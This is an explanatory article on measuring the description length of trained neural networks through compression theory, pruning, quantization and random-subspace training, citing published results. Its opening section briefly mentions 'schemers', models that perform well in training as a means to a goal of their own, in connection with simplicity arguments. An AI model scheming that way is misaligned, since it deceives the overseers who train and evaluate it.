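# The compressibility of trained neural networks as a measure of description length

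## What it means to describe a network in fewer bits

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers called weights, from thousands in small networks to billions in large language models. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights, or store each one with far less precision, and the network still does nearly the same job. They do this mostly to save memory and computing time. Theorists are interested because a network that fits into fewer bits may, in some sense, have learned something simpler. This inference needs care because people use the same name for several different measures of size.

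Training sets the weights. The network usually starts with random weights, and a training program runs it on examples, such as images with labels or text with the next word hidden. A loss function scores each output, with a lower score for a better prediction. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. They are somewhere in the weights and hard to read off, so even a crude overall measure of them would be useful.

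One use for such a number is to explain why large networks generalize. Many have more weights than training examples, enough to memorize the examples, yet they predict well on new data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains this with a bound: expected error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the model's compressed size. Even a huge network can therefore generalize well if the solution it reaches has a short description. The other use is to test claims about which solutions training tends to find. If training favours simpler goals, the goal an AI system acquires depends partly on which goals take fewer bits to describe. Some arguments about schemers (models that perform well in training as a means to a goal of their own) rely on this comparison.

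### Codes and shortest programs

A code gives each object in an agreed set its own string of 0s and 1s, from which a receiver can recover the object. The object's description length is the number of bits in that string. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats the block 0001, and a one-line program can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly contain the whole sequence. This is because there are 2^n sequences of length n and far fewer short strings to describe them. Under any code fixed beforehand, only about one sequence in 2^k gets a description more than k bits shorter than itself, so the chance of shortening a sequence of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is around one in a million.

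If the code is a general-purpose programming language, description length becomes Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. This version suits networks well because a receiver seldom starts from nothing. Someone who already has a pre-trained language model may need very few extra bits to obtain a slightly altered copy, although describing either model alone takes billions of bits. Even an ordinary file size is conditional, because it leaves out the software that runs the network.

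### Two-part codes and the prior

A network is also a model of data, and the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which goes back to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, judges models by how far they help to compress data. The sender first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with its help. The length of this two-part code is

L(H) − log₂ P(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that H takes and P(D|H) is the probability that H gives to the data. The second term rests on a general fact about codes: for any probability distribution there is a code that spends about −log₂ P bits on an outcome of probability P, so that likely outcomes get short strings. MDL prefers the H that makes the sum smallest.

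Suppose a sequence of 10,000 bits contains 2,000 ones in no apparent order. The hypothesis of a fair coin takes almost no bits to state, but the data then take 10,000 bits. The hypothesis of a coin that lands on 1 a fifth of the time takes about 14 bits, enough to state the number of ones, and reduces the data to about 7,219 bits. Writing the entire sequence into the hypothesis leaves nothing for the second part but adds 10,000 bits to L(H), so memorizing the data saves nothing. The biased coin gives the shortest total description of the three, at about 7,233 bits.

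Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a language model's usual training loss is the average of −log P over the tokens (word pieces) of the text, so the total loss, in bits, is the length of the second part of the description. If engineers drop one bit of precision from each of 100 million weights, they save 100 million bits in the first part. With a trillion tokens of data, this shortens the whole description only if the average loss rises by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

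Grünwald points out that L(H) depends on the code: the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another, which could make the procedure arbitrary. The shortest program would be the natural standard, but nobody can compute it in general. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted codes, simple enough that one can always compute the shortest description they allow, even though they will miss some regularities. The methods that compress networks are codes of this kind.

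Code lengths can also be read as probabilities. If no string in a code is the beginning of another, the quantities 2^−L(H) add up to at most one, so 2^−L(H) can serve as a prior, the probability of H before any data arrive. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) uses the prior P(h) = 2^−K(h)/Z, where K(h) is the length of the shortest program for h and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so 20 extra bits divide it by about a million.

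The world, or a training algorithm, need not respect this simplicity prior. Grünwald defends MDL's preference for simpler models as a strategy of inference, and denies that it involves any belief that they are more likely to be true. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), on the ideal method of prediction that weights programs by their length, also argues against relying on K, because any actual predictor must correspond to some computable description length. On this view, finding a simplicity bias in neural networks is only a starting point for explaining why they generalize.

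### Four sizes of one network

The raw size of a network's file is the number of weights times the bits per weight, so an untrained network takes up as much space as the same network after months of training.

A lossless compressor measures only the compressed size of a particular set of weights. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that fixes the rough magnitude) and seven for the fraction. *ZipNN* (2024) reports that standard compressors give mixed results on model files, and that compression improves when the exponents are separated from the other bits. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) measured several trained models and found that the eight exponent bits carry only about 2.7 to 3.3 bits of information, while the sign and fraction bits have almost no redundancy. The file could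 therefore shrink by about 30 per cent with every weight still exactly recoverable.

Different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent orderings, so a file that records one of them uses about 8,500 bits for information that does not affect the network's behaviour. A better measure of what the network has learned is the length of the shortest description of any network that behaves the same way or, in practice, within an agreed tolerance.

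A network is only one way to produce a behaviour. A network that adds whole numbers correctly might have a million weights, when a line of ordinary code would do. The shortest program of any kind that produces the behaviour can be no longer than the shortest network description plus the software that runs it.

In theory these two quantities are also close. Given a short program for the behaviour, a decoder could try every weight setting of a fixed architecture, test each on every possible input and stop at the first match. Its instructions would consist of the short program plus a description of the architecture and the search. This search would take too long to run in practice, so the gap may be very large for codes in actual use. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a related result without the search. For one family of networks, it shows that the smallest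 possible total size of the weights in a network that outputs a given complex string s grows in proportion to K(s)/log₂ K(s). Training may not find the network that achieves this minimum.

### Why every measured size is an upper bound

A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the weights. The shortest such program, whose length is called K, cannot be longer and may be far shorter. Trying all the shorter programs in turn won't reliably find it, because some of them run forever and no general test can identify which ones. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that a computer can produce better and better estimates of K from above, but that it is in general impossible to tell whether the current estimate is good.

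Lower bounds on complexity are harder to establish than upper bounds. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that every formal system has a constant L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity above L, even though nearly all strings have close to the maximum complexity for their length. L is often no more than a few thousand, so we can't expect to prove that a particular large network is complex.

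If one network compresses to 5 megabytes and another, by the same method, to 6, the first is not necessarily simpler, because the second may contain a regularity that the method misses. Grünwald and Vitányi defend using ordinary compressors such as gzip because many of them can be shown to compress "most" strings of interest to a size close to their Kolmogorov complexity, K. This defense applies to neural networks only if trained weights are among those strings. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) observes that earlier work on description-length measures for neural networks had not demonstrated any asymptotic guarantee on compression, and sets out to supply one for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

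Lossy methods, such as deleting or rounding some weights, produce a different network. Its size is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of some network within the tolerance, but not of the original weights. The former is often the more interesting quantity.

### Random weights from a short seed

Random weights show how loose an upper bound can be. Suppose a program has just initialized a network's 100 million BF16 weights with draws from a bell curve, producing a 200-megabyte raw file. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculate that a standard bell-curve draw in this format carries 10.464 bits of information, so an ideal lossless coder would shrink the file to about 131 megabytes. Nearly all of that saving comes from compressing the exponents. Compressing the sign and fraction bits along with them saves the remaining 0.081 bits per weight.

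Yet a very short program produced the whole file. Computers usually draw random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short number, the seed, into a long stream that looks random. The seed, the generator's code and a few lines setting the number and scale of the draws are enough to rebuild all 100 million weights bit for bit. Even if these take up ten kilobytes in total, the description is about 13,000 times shorter than the compressed file.

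A better compressor probably could not shrink the generator's output. Finzi and colleagues explain that the generator in JAX, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient test can distinguish its output from coin tosses, and a compressor that reliably shrank the output would be such a test.

If the numbers had come from physical noise, the file would compress to the same 131 megabytes, but this time that figure would be close to the true complexity of the weights. The network's behaviour might still be simple. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021; SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method) notes that randomly initialized weights have high Kolmogorov complexity, but that recent work suggests the functions they compute tend to be simple.

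A lossless coder shortens trained weights no more than random ones. The exponents that Bravo and colleagues measured carry slightly more information than the 2.545 bits that Zhu and colleagues give for normally distributed weights, and grouping neighbouring exponents in fours lowered the figure by at most 0.43 bits. By exact storage alone, a trained network looks about as complex as a random one. But Finzi and colleagues warn that storing the weights directly can greatly overestimate the information in them, particularly for large models trained on relatively little data. Once a lossless coder has shortened the exponents, most of what remains is fraction bits, which it can hardly shorten. The direct way to learn which of these bits the network needs is to change them and measure the loss.

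## Pruning and quantization as codes for weights

To measure a trained network's compressed size, one first sets a tolerance, which is the rise in loss one will accept. One then picks a compression method and applies it more and more strongly until the loss has risen by that amount. The compressed size is the number of bits in an encoding from which a receiver could rebuild the resulting weights, including every table, scale and list of positions that the decoder uses.

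Urdshals and colleagues applied a simple version of this to Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. They clamped each weight to a range around zero, rounded it to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, and searched for the range that raised the loss least. A grid of n values takes log₂ n bits per weight. They then looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, roughly where their plots of loss against grid size bend.

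That is a loose tolerance by engineering standards. Engineers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A rise of 0.5 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. In *LazyWeights*, Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026) looked for the smallest file whose perplexity stayed within 1 per cent of the original, and the smallest within 3.5 per cent. These limits allow the loss to rise by about 0.01 and 0.034 respectively. The same network has a different compressed size at each tolerance, so a size means little unless the tolerance is also given.

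### Choosing which weights to delete

Pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, regardless of how sensitive the loss is to each one. Near a minimum the loss has almost no slope, so changing a single weight by δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Deleting a weight w therefore raises the loss by about ½hw². Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 increases the loss by about 0.5, while deleting a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 increases it by only about 0.05, but magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla ranked weights by this estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), the origin of second-order pruning.

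Individual curvatures miss the way weights can stand in for each other. Suppose two inputs to a unit are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Deleting the second weight and raising the first to 0.8 changes nothing. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 successor by Babak Hassibi and colleagues, calculates such corrections from the Hessian H, the matrix of all the second derivatives of the loss. The error from deleting weight m is proportional to

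w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

and the same inverse matrix gives the best adjustment to all the remaining weights. The trouble is that H has a row and a column for every weight, which rules out the direct calculation for a large network.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes one layer at a time. Frantar and Alistarh ran 128 passages of web text through the model, recorded the inputs to each layer, and looked for a sparse weight matrix whose outputs on those inputs stayed close to the original outputs. For this narrower problem, the Hessian for each row of the matrix depends only on the layer's inputs. But different rows lose different weights, so each row would still need its own inverse Hessian. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right and adjusts only the weights further right to compensate for the error, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. Pruning a model with 175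 billion weights took about four hours on one graphics processor.

The main test of SparseGPT used OPT-175B, an open language model from Meta, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Magnitude pruning of half the weights raised perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000. Pruning the same number with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 8.21, although the slight improvement over the unpruned model seems specific to that dataset. SparseGPT raised the perplexity of the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million weights, from 27.66 to 36.85.

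### The cost of the mask

Half the weights gone does not mean half the bits gone, because the receiver has to know which half. Take a layer with one million 16-bit weights, or 16 million bits. Suppose pruning keeps 100,000 of them and the encoder stores each at 4 bits. The values then take 400,000 bits, which looks like a 40-fold saving. The decoder also needs the mask, the record of which positions are non-zero. Listing the surviving positions would take about 20 bits each, or two million bits, and a plain bitmap with one bit per position would take a million. A better coder exploits the fact that zeros are nine times as common as survivors. If a fraction p of the weights survives, in no particular pattern, each position carries

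H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For p = 0.1 this is 0.469, so the mask takes about 469,000 bits. The total is 869,000 bits and the true saving is about 18-fold. The mask costs more than the values, and with heavier pruning the imbalance grows. If only 1 per cent of the weights survive, the values take 40,000 bits and the mask about 81,000.

A mask with a regular pattern takes fewer bits to record. Deleting a whole column of the matrix takes only one bit to record, but it does far more harm than deleting weights individually. Frantar and Alistarh note that ResNet-50, an image classifier, can easily lose 90 per cent of its weights individually, while removing more than half of them in columns is difficult even with extensive retraining. Some graphics processors support a compromise called 2:4 sparsity, in which exactly two of every four consecutive weights are zero.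 There are six ways to choose the two, so this mask needs log₂ 6 bits for every four weights, or 0.65 bits per weight, compared with 1 bit when any half of the weights may be removed. On OPT-175B, perplexity was 8.74 with the 2:4 mask and 8.21 with the unrestricted one.

### Rounding with error correction

Quantization keeps every weight but restricts it to a small set of values, 16 of them if each weight gets 4 bits. The obvious method is to round each weight to the nearest allowed value. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much as possible of the resulting change in the layer's output. The adjustment uses the formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon, with the rounding error in place of the deleted weight, since deleting a weight amounts to rounding it to zero.

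In the GPTQ tests, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised it to 10.54 and GPTQ to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised it to about 7,300 and GPTQ to 8.68. The plainly rounded 4-bit model did worse than the 13-billion-weight OPT model at 16 bits, which scored 10.13 and takes up less than a third as many bits in total.

The nominal number of bits per weight also excludes the bits needed to describe the quantization grid. Each grid has a scale, the distance between neighbouring values, and accuracy improves if each small group of weights has its own. In GPTQ's 3-bit format, separate grids for groups of 128 weights add about 0.15 bits per weight. This overhead matters more at 2 bits. With groups of 32, OPT-175B reached a perplexity of 8.94, but the nominally 2-bit model used about 2.6 bits per weight.

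Rounding weights one at a time also wastes codes. If each of eight weights has four allowed values, the 65,536 combinations fill an eight-dimensional cube, and many of them lie in corners where trained weights seldom fall. *QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) rounds eight weights together instead. It first mixes the weights of each matrix with a reversible transform and random sign flips, which spreads out unusually large values and leaves numbers that roughly follow a bell curve. It then replaces each group of eight with the nearest of 65,536 points in a ball-shaped part of the E8 lattice, which gives the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. Identifying a point takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight.

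The receiver also needs the list of points. An arbitrary codebook of that size would take up a mebibyte, adding half a bit per weight to a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns. The lattice is so symmetrical that QuIP# stores only 256 points, in one kibibyte. Eight bits of each code select a stored point, seven fix the signs of its coordinates (the eighth sign follows from the others), and the last bit selects a small shift. The random sign flips add less than 0.01 bits per weight. Llama 2 70B, another open model from Meta, had a perplexity of 3.32 at 16 bits per weight, which rose with QuIP# to 3.38 at 4 bits, 3.56 at 3 bits and 4.16 at 2 bits.

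QTIP, a later method from the same line of work, encodes hundreds of weights together. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that QuIP# and QTIP come close to the rate-distortion bound for numbers drawn from a bell curve. This bound is the minimum number of bits any code needs to reproduce such numbers to a given average squared error. The paper also points out that the bell curve is an assumed model of the weights, not a proven property. The bound applies to reproducing random numbers, so it does not limit how short a description of a network with the same behavior could be.

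### Entropy coding

Rounded weights cluster around zero, so a lossless entropy coder can shrink the file further by giving common values shorter bit strings. For a coder that treats each weight separately, the lowest possible average number of bits per weight is the entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the values, where p is the share of weights with each value. Huffman coding must use a whole number of bits for every symbol, so it usually misses this limit by a few per cent. Arithmetic coding and a newer family, asymmetric numeral systems, come closer. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, rate Huffman coding at 90 to 95 per cent of the ideal and asymmetric numeral systems at over 99 per cent.

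An entropy coder also makes a separate mask unnecessary. In the example of the million weights, zero can be coded as one more symbol, with probability 0.9, alongside the 16 values of the unpruned weights. Distinguishing zero from non-zero takes an average of 0.469 bits per weight. The tenth of the weights that are non-zero take another 4 bits each, which adds 0.4 bits per weight on average. The total is 0.869 bits per weight, the same as for the mask and values together.

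How a method rounds weights determines how much an entropy coder can save. Common formats fit a separate grid to each small block of weights so that the block uses all the available values. This suits a file with a fixed number of bits per weight, but it leaves an entropy coder little redundancy to remove. Sanyal and colleagues made neighbouring blocks share a grid, widened the steps by up to half, and relied on GPTQ's error correction to limit the loss of quality. They then applied Huffman coding, mostly to pairs of weights. On three small language models, their files were 5.7 to 31.4 per cent smaller than the best format in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, at the same perplexity budget. *Float8@2bits* (2026) further separates the format used for arithmetic from the one used for storage. Its method keeps each weight in an 8-bit number format but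 chooses values that an entropy coder can store in about 2 bits on average.

Quantized weights can have low entropy even when the network no longer works well. Tan and colleagues report that weights in plain 4-bit formats carry six to ten times less information than their width suggests, and conclude that savings of up to tenfold are possible without changing any weight. This implies an entropy of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 bits per weight, which is possible only if most weights have been rounded to a single value. The saving is lossless relative to the rounded weights, but the rounding may already have ruined the network. Formats with a separate scale for each group of weights preserve accuracy better, but they use only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many bits as their entropy requires, so there is less to save.

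### How far language models compress

The table compares some of these results. Except for the Mistral-7B figure, the sizes exclude embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and small items such as scales.

| Model | Method | Bits per weight | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Half the weights deleted, rest at 16 bits (Frantar and Alistarh) | 9 | 8.35 → 8.21 |
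| OPT-175B | Half the weights deleted, rest at 4 bits (Frantar and Alistarh) | 3 | 8.35 → 8.29 |
| OPT-175B | GPTQ (Frantar and colleagues) | 3 | 8.34 → 8.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | QuIP# (Tseng and colleagues) | 3 | 3.32 → 3.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | QuIP# (Tseng and colleagues) | 2 | 3.32 → 4.16 |
| Mistral-7B | Wider grids and Huffman coding (Sanyal and colleagues) | 3.89 | at most 3.5% higher |

Quantizing a large model to four bits per weight degrades it very little, and three bits degrades it somewhat more. Two bits degrades it noticeably, but the result can still be better than a smaller model that takes more space. Llama 2 70B at 2 bits per weight takes 140 billion bits and reaches a perplexity of 4.16, while the 13-billion-weight version at 16 bits takes 208 billion bits and reaches a worse perplexity of 4.88. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization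 Bounds on Larger Language Models*, computed their bounds from models that QuIP# had compressed to between 2 and 4 bits per weight.

About 4 bits per weight is still normal in work from 2026. *EntroPack* (2026) stores the main weight matrices of Qwen3.8-27B at 4.03 bits per weight, about a quarter of their original size. Its coder can target any average size, not just a whole number of bits.

### Longer training makes rounding costlier

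Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, asked how the damage from quantization depends on training. They trained models of 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then quantized them with GPTQ. The rise in loss, δ, fitted the formula

δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits per weight after quantization, and C, a, b and c are positive constants. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. It also grows exponentially as the bits are taken away. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data may have compressed more information into its weights, which would make any disturbance more harmful.

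The effect matters because developers often train far beyond the 20 or so tokens per weight that make the best use of a fixed computing budget. Kumar and colleagues put Llama-3-8B at about 2,000 tokens per weight. Their formula implies that, past some point, more training data makes a model worse once it is quantized. It also offers a reason why large models seem easier to compress, which Frantar and Alistarh tentatively attributed to excess weights. If all the models in a family train on the same text, the largest has the fewest tokens per weight.

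*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and extrapolated it to models trained on 100 trillion tokens, though its Pythia experiments stopped at 300 billion. Its fits also mainly cover models with a single stage of pre-training, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Urdshals and colleagues later found that Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights needed an increasingly fine quantization grid over much of training, and related this to the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

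The growing compressed size measures how many bits it takes to preserve what each checkpoint can do, including anything earlier checkpoints could not. This growth alone does not show that a network becomes more complex as it trains, because the tolerance is relative. Each checkpoint's loss may rise by only a fixed amount above its own uncompressed value, so a better model has to meet a stricter standard. Until the point where more training does harm, according to Kumar and colleagues' formula, the longer-trained model still has the lower loss after both are quantized to the same number of bits. To reach a fixed loss, it would therefore need no more bits than the less-trained model, and perhaps fewer.

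Engineers can also impose low precision during training, so that the network adapts to it. Kumar and colleagues found that such a network performs like a full-precision one with fewer weights, an effective number of

N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is another fitted constant. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a law of the same kind to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights, counting the bits for scales as part of the precision. This kind of training may yield a shorter network with the same loss, but it produces a new network, and its size is no estimate of how far an existing one will compress.

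### Different codes give different sizes

Most of these formats are designed partly to suit hardware. QuIP# has a small codebook because it must fit in a processor's fastest memory, and Tseng and colleagues expect that a slower method could achieve better quality. Sanyal and colleagues used only grids that existing software can read. Someone who wanted only the shortest description could drop these constraints, even if decoding then took days.

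Formats that use the same number of bits can do different amounts of damage. *EntroPack* compares two common 4.5-bit formats on Z-Image-Turbo, an image generator. NF4 changed the weights by 9.4 per cent and the network's output by 25.8 per cent, while FP4 changed them by 12.7 and 31.6 per cent. Files that meet the same perplexity budget can also differ in performance. One of Sanyal and colleagues' files scored 3.2 points lower on school mathematics problems than the llama.cpp file it replaced, although both met the same budget.

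When comparing two networks, the more serious difficulty is that the choice of compression method can reverse which one appears simpler. Quantizing two OPT models to 3 bits with GPTQ raised the perplexity of the 30-billion-weight model from 9.56 to 10.27 and that of the 66-billion-weight model from 9.34 to 14.16. By this test, the larger model is much harder to compress. Deleting half of each model's weights with SparseGPT raised the smaller model's perplexity to 9.79 and slightly lowered the larger model's, to 9.32. Frantar and colleagues noticed that many units in the early layers of the 66-billion-weight model are dead, and suspect that this is why it quantizes badly. However, dead units contribute nothing to the output, so a shorter description could leave them out.

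## Random subspaces and distillation as shorter descriptions

Pruning and quantization start from the trained weights and change them as little as possible, so they would miss a much smaller network that did the same job with quite different weights. Researchers can instead train again under a restriction that guarantees a short description. They either keep the original architecture and limit how its weights can vary, or train a smaller network to imitate the original.

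### Training in a random subspace

Ordinary training can move a network's D weights, written as one long list θ, in any of D directions. Subspace training instead sets

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is a random starting point, w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns that turns a change in w into a change in all the weights. The training program keeps θ₀ and P fixed and adjusts only w, which starts at zero. Since a pseudorandom generator can rebuild θ₀ and P from their seeds, the sender transmits only the seeds and w. The finished network has as many weights as before and runs no faster, but d numbers determine all of them.

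Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, used this method to measure how many adjustable numbers a task needs. They begin with a toy problem with 1,000 weights. The loss is zero when the first hundred weights sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the weights can move without raising the loss. A random subspace of ten dimensions will almost surely contain a solution, while one of nine dimensions almost surely won't. The problem's intrinsic dimension is therefore 10.

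Nobody can count the conditions in a real task, so Li and colleagues trained networks with larger and larger d and recorded the d at which performance first reached 90 per cent of a normally trained network's. They also tried requiring full performance, but the dimension then varied widely with tiny changes in accuracy. The table gives some of their results. MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, while a fully connected one has a separate weight for every pixel.

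| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

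At 32 bits per number, the fully connected MNIST network shrinks from about 800 kilobytes to about 3. Its accuracy is poor by the standards of the field, so Li and colleagues trained 1,000 ordinary small networks to see whether they could do as well with equally few weights. At most levels of accuracy, training in the subspace needed fewer adjustable numbers. Some tasks need very few dimensions. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained to solve a differential equation reached the same loss in a ten-dimensional subspace as in unrestricted training, though more slowly.

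The size of the network had little effect on the intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues compared 20 fully connected networks on MNIST whose numbers of weights differed by a factor of 24. The intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation was probably noise. Nearly every added weight adds another direction in which the solution can move freely. The task matters far more. To memorize random labels for 50,000 images, a network needed 3.8 adjustable numbers per label.

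Intrinsic dimension measures how hard a task is for a given architecture. Li and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every MNIST image in the same random order. The fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, because it treats all pixel positions alike, but the convolutional network needed 1,400 instead of 290. A program could undo the shuffle with a list of the 784 pixel positions, which takes about 6,400 bits, so the shortest programs for the two tasks can differ in length by little more than that. The convolutional network's 1,110 extra numbers take 35,520 bits at 32 bits each.

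### When a random subspace contains a solution

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define the idea exactly in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Let Θ be the set of all weight settings that solve the task. The intrinsic dimension of Θ is the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets Θ with probability one. This depends on the overall shape of Θ as well as its ordinary dimension. In three-dimensional space, almost every line crosses a given plane, so the plane has intrinsic dimension 1. The surface of a ball is also two-dimensional, but a random line or plane can miss it, so its intrinsic dimension is 3.

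They then calculated the dimension for a task whose solutions they could list. One network with a single hidden layer of R units generates the data, and a wider network with M units learns to reproduce it. If the networks have k inputs, with k at least 5, and data are unlimited, the intrinsic dimension lies between

R(k − 2) + M and R(k + 1) + M

With 10 inputs, 20 units in the generating network and 100 in the learner, this gives a value between 260 and 320, although the learner has 1,200 weights. Adding a unit to the learner adds 12 weights but raises both limits by only 1. Adding a unit to the generating network, which makes the task harder, raises the limits by 8 and 11 respectively.

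Training can fail to find a solution even when the subspace contains one. When Araya and colleagues ran the experiment with 10 or 20 inputs, training first succeeded at a dimension within the calculated range. With 30 and 50 inputs, it needed more dimensions than the range's upper limit, probably because the search had become harder. A measured intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the training method and may be too high. It is still a valid upper bound, because training found a solution of that size.

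### From dimensions to bits

Li and colleagues read d as an upper bound on description length, counted in numbers of fixed precision. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, reduced the precision as well. They restricted each entry of w to one of L values, or levels, and let training choose the levels along with w. Rounding to the nearest level has no useful slope for training to follow, so their program calculates the adjustment to w as if the rounding step were absent. An arithmetic coder then encodes the entries. The compressed size in bits is at most

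⌈d·H(p)⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2

where H(p) is the entropy of the levels in use and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The first term encodes the entries of w. Each level then takes 16 bits to state its value and ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits to state how often it occurs, which the decoder needs in order to read the code. The last 2 bits allow for the coder's overhead.

Suppose d = 1,000, L = 7 and the entropy is 2.5 bits per entry. The entries take 2,500 bits, the table of levels takes 7 × (16 + 10) = 182, and overhead adds 2, for a total of 2,684 bits. That is about a third of a kilobyte for the whole network. Storing the same w at 32 bits per entry would take 32,000 bits. Another 23 bits or so record the message's length so that the decoder knows where it ends.

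A sender could also hide information in the choice of settings by trying many and keeping whichever suits the data best. Lotfi and colleagues therefore count these choices in the description length. Selecting one of eight learning rates, for example, adds 3 bits. They treat the random seed as known to the receiver, which is fair if they fixed it in advance. Anyone who tried 1,024 seeds and kept the best would have to add another 10 bits.

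The matrix P adds nothing to the length of the description, but using it takes a lot of memory and computation. For 500,000 weights and d = 1,000, it has 500 million entries. Lotfi and colleagues instead built it from two much smaller random matrices and found that this worked almost as well as drawing every entry separately.

Lotfi and colleagues also pruned networks and encoded the remaining weights with the same quantizer and arithmetic coder. For MNIST, their best subspace network took 0.4 kilobytes and the pruned network took 6.5. For CIFAR-10, the sizes were 1.2 and 57.8 kilobytes. The pruned network was that large because pruning could remove only about half the weights before accuracy dropped sharply. The comparison does not hold accuracy fixed, because they chose the subspace networks to give the best guarantee on error, which improves with smaller size as well as higher accuracy.

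In Araya and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, pruned networks that received further training often needed fewer non-zero weights than random subspaces needed dimensions. But the weight count leaves out the mask that records which weights survive, whereas the dimension count leaves out the seed that regenerates the subspace. When pruning removes 98.8 per cent of the weights, as Lotfi and colleagues did on MNIST, an ideal code for an irregular mask takes about 7.8 bits per surviving weight. That is nearly three times the total for each entry of w in the example above, which includes both the values and the table.

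### Low-rank adapters in a subspace

The networks reachable by subspace training all lie on a flat plane through θ₀. Lotfi and colleagues doubted that their code was close to the theoretical limit, and suggested that a nonlinear scheme might compress large models further. For language models they found one in the low-rank adapter (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues had proposed in 2021. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

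W = W₀ + UV

If W₀ is an a × b matrix, then U is a × r and V is r × b, where r is a small number called the rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Engineers normally use adapters to adjust a pre-trained model, so most of the adjusted model's ability comes from W₀.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead trained adapters on top of random weights and placed the adapters themselves in a random subspace. Their method, SubLoRA, sets

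θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

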